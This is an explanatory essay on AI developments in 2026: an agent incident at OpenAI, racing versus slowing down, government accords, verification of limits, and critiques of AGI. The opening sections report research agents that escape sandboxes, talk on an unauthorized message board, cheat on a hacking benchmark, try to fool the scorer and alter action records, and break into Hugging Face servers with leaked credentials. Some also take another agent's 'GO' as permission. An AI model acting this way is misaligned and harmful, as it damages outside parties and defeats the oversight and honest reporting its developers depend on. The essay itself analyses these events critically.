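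The trouble began in May, while OpenAI was training research models it did not plan to release. It ran the agents in "sandboxes", isolated virtual computers meant to keep most of them off the internet and apart from one another. On May 12, an agent left a note in a shared software store, asking others for a missing file. Agents later used the store as a message board, and by late May some had found a way onto the internet. One of OpenAI's teams noticed both problems, but the leaders who later dealt with the security breach did not realize how serious these problems were.

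By July 4, the agents were using the store so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI's security team closed some of the gaps and rebuilt the store, which erased the message board. The company then resumed its tests, and by July 8 the agents had set up a new board.

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to find out how well its models could hack and what safeguards they would need. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

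Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used the board between July 7 and 13. Within four hours, they found a way to produce the answer to any task without solving it.

The agents then tried to hide their cheating. They had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that its automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. They tried to manipulate the scorer, make their targets easier to attack and alter the records of their actions.

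About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. One agent had found login details for Hugging Face accounts on the public internet and shared them. Over the following days, agents gained control of dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. They also broke into an application hosted by another company, Modal, and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network.

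The attack could not have improved their scores. OpenAI was using its own version of the scorer, which did not check how an agent had found an answer.

Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". Another hesitated because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. It continued after a different agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and treated this message as authorization.

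Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether its data was affected, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible only after an internal alert on July 19, and it said so publicly on July 21.

Amodei acknowledges similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic. These included agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR has documented dozens more cases across all the major AI companies in which agents acted against their developers' or users' intentions.

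### Did haste cause the attack?

OpenAI blames the agents' tendency to cheat, persist at seemingly impossible tasks, communicate without authorization and adopt one another's goals. It also accepts that it failed to use its best safeguards and missed early warnings, but it does not list haste among the causes.

The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research could not settle whether competition had weakened safety work. They took no payment, but they relied on transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Their agreement with the company also excluded how well its safeguards worked and how well it responded, the areas where haste would be easiest to find.

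There are good reasons to think the agents would have misbehaved even without a race. Researchers have known for at least a decade that AI systems may find unintended ways to earn a reward. OpenAI examined a training run that helped produce the main model involved and found that attempts to get around the rules had become more common and that the training had reinforced them. A slower company using the same methods could have trained the same habits into its agents. The tests were themselves a form of safety work, and the agents got out partly through software flaws nobody had known about.

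There is a stronger case that haste explains OpenAI's failure to stop the agents. The company already had a system that monitored agents' written reasoning, but did not use it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company also found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during the test, but it had not used those either.

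OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had left the model unmonitored because it underestimated what the model could do, Constantin reports. A company without competitors could make the same mistake. But OpenAI also resumed testing within days of the July breach, before it understood what the agents had been doing. With more time, its staff might have connected the breach with the warnings from May.

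Haste therefore probably did little to create the agents' bad habits, but it may have given the agents more time to act on them. No published evidence shows that fear of a competitor influenced the decision to resume testing. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October, also found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents.

Slow detection will become more dangerous as agents improve. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months, a similar group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

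### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Competition could also make AI safer. Amodei has aimed to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that developers start to compete on safety as well as capability. He calls this a "race to the top". A company probably has to stay near the frontier for this to work, because rivals have little reason to copy one that is losing.

The spread of safety frameworks is good evidence for his view. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised in Seoul to publish frameworks. Governments have since turned parts of this voluntary practice into law. In 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how it meets the requirements of California's law and the European Union's code of practice.

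But companies can copy weaknesses too. Anthropic's policy allowed for changes in response to less careful rivals before OpenAI added its own clause about such rivals. OpenAI may have reached the idea independently, but Anthropic's example would at least have made the clause easier to defend.

Outside access to AI companies is a more recent example. In September 2026, Amodei promised to give independent evaluators lasting access to Anthropic, similar to what employees have, and called on governments to require the same of other companies. Two months later, OpenAI began its own program with four outside organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Anthropic's promise may have encouraged this, but OpenAI had already invited METR in after the Hugging Face attack and had its own reasons to rebuild trust.

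Anthropic's strategy for influencing its rivals also adds to the competition, because it requires building some of the world's most capable models, and each new one puts pressure on OpenAI and Google to respond. Amodei argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. That is a reason for democracies to build AI, but it does not show that adding another leading company makes the competition safer. That effect is hard to establish because nobody can observe how OpenAI would have behaved if Anthropic had never existed.

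### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a developer in a close race can still put safety first. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

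OpenAI also slowed down in August, even though its competitors had not agreed to stop. It paused about two weeks of training on models it planned to release, put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, and moved staff to safety and security. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition always leads companies to press ahead, but it fits models in which developers become more careful once they see that the danger is high.

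OpenAI probably lost little by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers would have disliked a model that deceived them or ignored their instructions. A harder test would be whether a company holds back a model that has a dangerous flaw customers cannot see and no replacement due within weeks.

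It is also unclear whether a race to the top influenced the decision. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had strong reasons to avoid another accident, regardless of what Anthropic did.

### Resignations and dismissals

Some of the strongest criticism of the race to the top comes from inside the companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote about Anthropic and OpenAI, "Neither company is acting responsibly". *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that Coxon accused both companies of racing toward superintelligence that could improve itself and of "gambling with our lives".

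Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believes Anthropic is "trying its best" but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one. Pachocki similarly wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep advancing responsibly at top speed for much longer.

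People who resign are not a representative sample of staff, and employees who still trust their company have less reason to speak out. The statements from Hubinger and Pachocki are therefore especially informative, because both have stayed and have an interest in their companies' success. Their statements support Coxon's view that safety research is behind, but not the charge that the companies are acting irresponsibly.

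David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety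 researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The public evidence does not show who is right, but the dismissals could weaken safety work even if OpenAI's account is accurate. The three researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement. Outside evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, and employees may say less if they are unsure which conversations could get them fired.

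The day before OpenAI's announcement, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Whether leaving would help depends partly on how much influence safety researchers have within these companies. If their tests led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, a company without them might have released it. If they rarely change such decisions, their presence may help a company's reputation more than it helps safety. Leaving could also slow a company down by making it harder to recruit, but that would give an advantage to a rival whose researchers stayed.

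## Can developers and governments agree to slow down?

People who defend racing most often argue that nobody can stop alone, because a company or country that slows down loses its lead to a less careful rival. Anyone who believes this should be willing to slow down if everyone else does. In 2026, the leaders of the biggest American developers said they were willing. By early December, they had not agreed on a limit, and neither the American nor the Chinese government had set one.

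### Calls for a slower pace

In January, Hassabis and Amodei each said they would favor a pause if every other developer joined. Such a promise commits them to little while the others are unlikely to join. But it suggests they see the race as a problem of trust rather than a true prisoner's dilemma.

In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers took a similar position in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, Legg, Sutskever and Pachocki. They warn that automated AI research could speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Because the technical and political tools for slowing down do not exist, they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop them, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

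John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to create common knowledge. Each company now knows that senior people at the others see a possible need to coordinate, and knows that the others know it too. Schulman also wants the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Sutskever said that a slowdown would work only if it were international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

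Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped word the statement and that he had talked to White House officials about the need for a slower pace, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

OpenAI's own appeal followed in early September. Pachocki wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that the company called for mandatory national safety requirements and said it would keep supporting state laws. According to Curi and colleagues, New York State Assembly member Alex Bores replied that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. OpenAI's lobbying on specific bills in Congress will therefore be better evidence of its position than its appeal.

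### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the most detailed plan from any company leader. It has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, with offices, badges and company laptops. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way.
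2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without checks. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for its rivals. That step makes the other two easier to verify, but it does not by itself slow anyone down.

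Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for one. Models then could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn how to align powerful AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can examine, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

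Amodei's argument is convincing for alignment research but weaker for everything else a pause could have provided. Governments could have spent 2023 working out how to count chips, inspect data centers and share information about accidents, none of which requires a model capable of deception. Three years later, the July signatories were asking for some of these tools. The argument could also justify postponing a pause forever, because next year's models will be even better to study. Amodei avoids this problem by warning that agents could soon take over much of the internet.

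### How rivals and governments responded

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday. Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. Altman agreed and promised outside evaluators the same kind of access at OpenAI. Hassabis gave more cautious support. None of them named a rate of progress his company would accept or a date by which it would slow down.

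The Trump administration had already rejected the idea. Four days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said "We can't pause" because China would not. He also said that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". His argument combines the rivalry claim with the most extreme form of the priority claim. Trump responded to the new calls by saying that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, according to *Pacing The Frontier*, a TechRadar article on the reactions.

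Beijing was also hostile, dismissing the calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that confrontation would disrupt the global governance of AI. Amodei had given China reasons for suspicion. He wrote that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world and promised that the United States could pace development without losing its own lead. A country that is behind has little to gain from an agreement that keeps it there, unless it also fears the technology or gets something in return.

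Bessent's claim that China would not pause was a prediction, since neither government had publicly offered the other any terms. China's response made the prediction look more plausible, but it was rejecting an American executive's essay, not a proposal from the US government.

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, accepts that the risks are real and that much of what the executives say is reasonable. But in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Goertzel (2026) argues that their worry is mixed with "crass self-interest" and elitism. He distrusts plans that depend on putting AGI in the right hands, because self-interest and the urge to dominate can distort the behavior of any person, company or country. This criticism applies most to the second step, which would leave a few companies in a few countries deciding how fast everyone's AI improves.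 It does not refute the case for slowing down, because a self-interested person can still be right about a danger.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the accord does not apply only to systems that far surpass people.

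*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the companies promised. The accord had no deadlines until the companies met officials on December 3 and accepted the deadlines in the table, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Layer | What the company promises | Deadline |
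|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment during training and use, and stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Publish a roadmap by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by December 31 |
| External auditor | Independently assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by December 31 |
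| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the controls and the audits | Aim to hold a meeting by January 31 |

The accord sets the deadlines in the table but does not limit how fast a company may improve its models. An audit might slow a company if it found a serious fault that took months to fix, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord also sets no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding", and The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) notes that it leaves the consequences unclear.

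Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Scott Kupor, one of the officials responsible for carrying it out, believes that audits and reports to boards have serious consequences under securities law. If an auditor warned a company's directors of a danger and the company told investors that all was well, the company could face claims for misleading them. That gives companies a reason to disclose risks honestly, but they can do so and keep racing. Anthropic warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while it prepared to sell them shares.

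### What has happened since

A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, now oversees the accord. Its charter, adopted on October 15, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to recommend how the government should handle AI. The task force agreed to commission a report on the risks and plans a system for companies to report hacks and other incidents early. It told companies that delays and a failure to take responsibility would "not be tolerated", but did not discuss any new laws or rules at the October 15 meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

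Its leaders disagree about how much oversight AI needs, though Kupor says they all agree that "we need to win". He argues that a fixed law could be out of date almost immediately. Treasury Secretary Bessent opposes a pause, but Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that he has quietly encouraged some oversight, including voluntary government reviews of new models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have put top models through these reviews.

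The first of Amodei's steps has made the most progress, since OpenAI has now begun its own evaluator program. The second has produced shared promises about controls, but no shared limit on progress. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new flagship models in November. They may still have slowed down, but neither has publicly promised to keep to a particular pace.

The companies have also shown that a short delay does not require an agreement. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and held back GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn while its rivals continued. The claim that nobody can stop alone is therefore too strong. A company can withstand a delay of a few weeks, but the record does not show that it could withstand the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

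### Bills that could limit the pace

Congress could impose limits that the companies have not agreed to among themselves. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals, none of which was law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
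- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

Approval before release might not slow development, because a company could keep improving a model internally and use it to build the next one. The SAFE AI Act addresses this problem more directly, and it partly addresses Kupor's objection to fixed rules because a regulator could adjust a limit as the technology changed.

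But the SAFE AI Act is only a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in mid-2028. Amodei warned that agents could take over the internet between March and September 2027.

### Talks between the United States and China

After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel would be useful even if neither country slowed down. If an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese computers, for example, Washington could explain that the attack was an accident before China treated it as an act of war.

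Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the Chinese account of the talks called for AI to remain "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of that agreement in any written statement after the talks.

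None of these reported commitments limits the pace of development, but they weaken the claim that China will not discuss restraint. If both governments believe that AI must stay under human control, they share a reason to slow down whenever developers cannot ensure that control.

Fear could also partly replace trust between the governments. If both came to share Aguirre's view that nobody could control superintelligence, each could restrain its own companies out of self-interest and negotiate mainly about how to stop others. Neither government acts as if it believes this yet. A campaign called Team Human, which began in the autumn, is trying to build public demand for an international agreement to slow AI.

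### Does safety research need faster progress?

Some critics of a slowdown argue that researchers can learn to control powerful AI only by building it. Bostrom's advice to reach AGI quickly and then pause depends on a version of this argument. If it is right, slowing down early wastes time that would be more useful later.

Amodei replies that today's models already provide far more to study than researchers have had time to examine. Training would also continue under pacing, so researchers would still get better models, only more slowly. The objection therefore affects when to slow down and by how much. It would justify racing only if what researchers learned from each new model reduced the danger by more than the model added. Hubinger and Pachocki, who lead research at two of the companies, both say safety is not keeping up.

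### Stored-up computing power

A pause could also make later progress more sudden. Suppose developers stop training larger models for two years while the world's computing power keeps doubling every six months. When the pause ends, the world has 16 times as much computing power as when it began. A developer could then make in one jump the progress that would otherwise have taken four steps, with no intermediate models to test along the way.

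Governments could prevent the jump by ending the pause gradually. If each new training run could use at most twice as much computing power as the last, with at least six months between runs, developers would still take all four steps. Limiting the rate of progress from the start, as Amodei proposes, would store up less computing power than a complete halt. Governments could also limit chip production, though people also need chips to use existing AI.

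Developers would still be tempted to use their unused chips. The longer a pause lasts, the more a developer could gain by breaking it, so a long pause would need stricter monitoring than a short one.

### Who gains from a slowdown?

Leading companies might use a slowdown to protect their position. Sacks and Emil Michael, a Pentagon official who helps lead the task force, worry that slower development or new regulation would reduce the competition that frontier companies face. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers have already complained about a voluntary framework that the White House and the major companies agreed to in August, because the government kept its rules private.

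Whether incumbents benefit depends on what the rules require or limit. Audits, evaluators and legal staff cost a small company a larger share of its budget, so requiring them of everyone would favor large companies. A limit only on how fast the most capable models could advance would at first favor smaller companies, which could keep catching up until the limit applied to them too. After that, it would tend to keep the leaders ahead.

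The companies' behavior gives mixed evidence about their motives. Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which may cost it money, but it was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Both actions are consistent with sincerely wanting everyone to slow down and also to stay ahead of them.

### Antitrust law

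Even companies that trusted one another might break the law by agreeing to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay better products could look like a cartel limiting supply. Safety may not be a sufficient defense. In 1978, the Supreme Court considered an engineers' association rule that stopped members from competing on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work, but the Court did not accept the dangers of competition as a justification for restricting it.

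Each developer can still legally slow down by itself, publish what it would do if others did the same, or share research on preventing accidents. An agreement on the pace of development is legally riskier, which is why Amodei wants governments to give such cooperation legal support, according to 华尔街见闻's *AI三大死敌罕见联手！马斯克、Aaltman支持Anthropic CEO“全球放缓AI”呼吁* (2026).

*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law. The commission could help by promising not to sue companies over safety agreements, but customers or rivals could still sue for damages. A law exempting these agreements would protect companies better. So would a limit set by Congress, because companies would then be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. Companies worried about antitrust law therefore have good reason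 to ask for legislation, and the government would have little basis for citing that law to refuse it.

### How much could a cheat gain?

The most serious objection to an agreement with China is that someone could cheat. But the agreement can work even if inspectors miss small violations, as long as they catch large ones before the cheater gains a decisive lead. Suppose all developers agree to move at half speed and one secretly continues at full speed. For every year it goes unnoticed, it pulls six months further ahead. If inspectors discover it after three months, it is only six weeks ahead, and the others can speed up again.

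The United States is ahead of China, but Amodei's plan would probably use up more than its lead if China did not slow down. DeepSeek's founder reportedly puts his company 12 to 18 months behind. If the United States delayed for one year, it would lose at least two-thirds of that lead, and in two years it would lose all of it and fall behind. The gap might close more slowly than that, because Chinese developers are short of chips and learn partly from American models, which would also be improving more slowly. Even so, the United States could safely trust China to slow down too for the first year or so only if it was confident about how far behind China was.

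Better intelligence about foreign AI development would help. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that American intelligence agencies collect and analyze more of it. The institute also recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that works with companies to test their models.

### What inspectors could check

Computing power is the easiest part of AI development to monitor, because large data centers need land, electricity and cooling. Outsiders can learn a lot from satellite images, but their estimates are rough. In Cottier and Bye's study of a data center in Inner Mongolia, the highest estimate of its capacity is about four times the lowest. Inspectors who could enter the building and count the chips would remove most of that uncertainty.

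A chip count also limits how large a training run can be. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If training uses 40% of that capacity, a site with the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, Cottier and Bye's central estimate, would need about five weeks to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold that California's law uses to define a frontier model. Across their full range of estimates, it would take about 20 to 80 days. Inspectors who visited every month and checked what the chips had been doing would have a good chance of noticing a run of that size before it finished.

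Finding out what the chips were used for is harder than counting them. A company can use the same chips to train a model or to serve customers, and the two look increasingly alike because developers now train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks. Inspectors would need records from inside the site and a way to confirm that nobody had altered them. China and the United States would both worry that inspections could expose trade secrets or military work.

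| What an agreement might limit | How to check it | What could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Size of data centers | Satellite images, power use, chip sales, visits | Many small sites; chips bought secretly |
| Size of training runs | Chip counts and computing records | Runs split across sites or disguised as customer use |
| Safety practices | Evaluators who work inside the company | Projects that the company hides from them |
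| Improvements in algorithms | Evaluators; interviews with staff | Most ideas, until someone uses them in a large model |

Embedded evaluators can see things that satellites cannot, such as which models a company is training and whether it ignores its own rules, but their value depends on their access. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, their agreement with OpenAI excluded some of the most important questions. Access guaranteed by law would be more reliable than access by invitation, which a company can withdraw if evaluators ask such questions. No public plan yet provides for American evaluators to work inside Chinese companies, or the reverse.

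### What could stay hidden

A finished model is a set of files that someone can copy and move, so inspectors cannot count models the way they count chips. Developers often have more capable systems than the public knows about. In September, days after releasing GPT-6 Astra as its most advanced product, OpenAI revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem. A rival watching only public releases would have underestimated OpenAI's capabilities. Employees can expose a hidden model if the law protects them, but this is more likely to work in the United States than in China.

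Better algorithms are even harder to detect, because a researcher can discover one with few chips and describe it in a few pages. They also weaken any fixed limit on computing power. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, then a year from now a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would achieve what takes 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> today. To keep permitted models from becoming more capable, governments would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year. As the limit fell, smaller data centers would be able to exceed it, and inspectors would have to find many more of them.

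## Is AGI the wrong goal, and who may choose one for humanity?

Developers could still build AGI later if they accepted inspections and limits that slowed the race. Some critics object to AGI itself, and most of their objections would apply even if only one company were building it.

### Six problems with AGI as a research goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 16 researchers from universities, nonprofits and companies including Google, want their field to stop treating AGI as its "north-star goal". They describe six problems that already make it hard for AI researchers to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse:

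- Illusion of consensus: people share a word and assume they share a goal. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the work it can do, but the company's agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined it as AI that could generate at least $100 billion in profits.
- Bad science: when a goal is vague, researchers can interpret almost any result as progress toward it. One team presented a model's ability to link objects with the wider scene in a picture as evidence of "imagination", without asking how far it resembled human imagination.
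- Presumed neutrality: calling a system intelligent involves a judgment about which abilities are worth having, much as calling a person healthy does. Proposals for a mathematical measure of "universal intelligence", including one that Legg co-wrote, leave that judgment unexamined.
- Goal lottery: luck and money can decide which goals researchers adopt. Deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, made its comeback in the 2010s partly because chips that suited it happened to be available. Researchers had neglected it for decades, while companies invested in programs that followed hand-written rules.
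- Generality debt: developers call a system general and put off deciding what it is for. The word has at least eight meanings in AI research, such as handling many tasks or coping with unfamiliar data. Engineers struggle to test a product under normal operating conditions if its maker says it works under any conditions.
- Exclusion: few of the people whom AI affects help to choose its goals. In 2015, image-recognition software mistook Black people for gorillas, and companies had still not solved the problem more than eight years later.

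Some of these examples show that the problem exists but are weaker evidence that AGI contributes to it. Image-recognition software is narrow AI, and it failed years before most companies talked about AGI. The case against AGI is clearest for the illusion of consensus and generality debt, because both problems come from the words "general" and "intelligence".

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their goals precisely, pursue many of them at once and give people outside the field a say in choosing them. For example, companies could divide their computing power among different goals and methods instead of using most of it for AGI. Unlike "solve intelligence", the first half of DeepMind's original plan, predicting the structure of every known protein is a precise goal, because a laboratory can check the predictions.

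Researchers could instead keep AGI as the goal and define it better. A 2023 proposal from Google DeepMind, for example, sorts AI into levels, much as engineers sort self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that such work helps, and that they cannot rule out a version of AGI that avoids all six problems, but they would still drop AGI as a goal for three reasons. First, people usually want AGI as a goal because it unites the whole field, which conflicts with pursuing many goals. Second, the word carries hopes and fears that no definition will remove, and companies can use both to ask for more money and power. Third, if the field needs one overarching goal, they think it should be to benefit people.

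That last reason is the weakest. "Benefiting people" is at least as vague as AGI, and Altman and Amodei would say it is why they are building AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that researchers already have good methods for checking whether a technology meets the needs of patients or customers. Researchers can use those methods to test whether a product works for its users, but not to decide whether a cancer drug or a tutor for every child should come first.

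### Do the results of 2026 answer the critics?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also worry that talk of AGI makes it harder to separate hype from reality. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, criticized AGI hype more bluntly in 2025, citing a survey in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. It also cited scholars who argue that AI cannot create anything and only reflects, compresses or remixes what people have made.

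The claim that AI cannot create anything is now very hard to defend, because Claude supplied a crucial idea for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and had no earlier proof to remix. The researchers in the survey may still be right, because AI does not yet meet the stricter definitions of AGI, and developers have added new training methods as well as making models bigger.

The objection that AGI is a vague goal still holds, however. OpenAI's president thinks AGI has arrived and Hassabis does not. More evidence about what the models can do would not settle their disagreement, because they mean different things by the term. There was no such dispute over the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians could check the proof.

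But the proof also counts against the advice to spread resources among many goals. Anthropic did not build Claude to do number theory. If the leading companies had divided their computing power among dozens of narrower projects in 2020, they might never have built a model that could help with the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody can know what those narrower projects would have produced instead. But building general models has clearly worked in mathematics, which suggests that AGI has been a useful direction for research even though it is a poor test of success.

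### Who benefits from the promise of AGI?

The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It thinks AGI is such an abstract and absolute goal that people put it ahead of everything else without asking how it would help. Its main example is Eric Schmidt, who played down the climate costs of AI by saying that people are not set up to coordinate on climate change. On this reasoning, the best hope is to build more data centers and let AGI solve the problem. The institute answers that progress on climate change depends largely on political will, international cooperation and help for people who lose their homes, and that a technical breakthrough would not supply any of these.

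In the institute's view, the promise of AGI also protects the companies pursuing it. Investors keep paying for data centers because AGI always seems close, and their money strengthens the few companies that already control the most data and computing power. Governments have an excuse to delay rules for the AI people use today, because the race seems to have its own momentum. In the 1980s, fear of Japan helped persuade the Reagan administration to spend $1 billion on a similar promise, a "Strategic Computing Initiative" for general advances in AI, which failed to meet its goals.

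The promise of AGI can also shift authority from people who know a subject to people who know AI. In 2023, researchers announced that a laboratory run by AI had discovered more than 40 new materials. Two chemists then found systematic errors in the work. The institute worries that nurses, teachers and other workers will lose their say over how employers use AI if everyone assumes AGI will soon know their jobs better than they do.

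Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, sees similar motives, although he fears that AGI will work and the institute doubts it. He argues that companies want AGI instead of better tools because it could replace workers one for one. Labor makes up a large share of a world economy worth about $100 trillion a year. AI companies, he says, expect employers to pay thousands of dollars a year to replace a worker, but don't expect a worker to pay that much for a productivity tool.

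A defender of AGI can fairly reply that a claim may be both profitable and true. Drug companies profit from saying that vaccines work, and vaccines do work. If AGI could do decades of medical research in a few years, a government would be foolish to ignore that possibility just because the people who predict it own shares. The institute's position also depends partly on its belief that today's models are shallow, which looks much less plausible after the results of 2026.

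Talk of AGI has not ended other arguments either. The institute thought that warnings about extinction help the industry, because they make its products look powerful and encourage an arms race with China. In 2026, opponents began to use those warnings against the companies in court, alongside complaints about present harms. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the states also want to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values.

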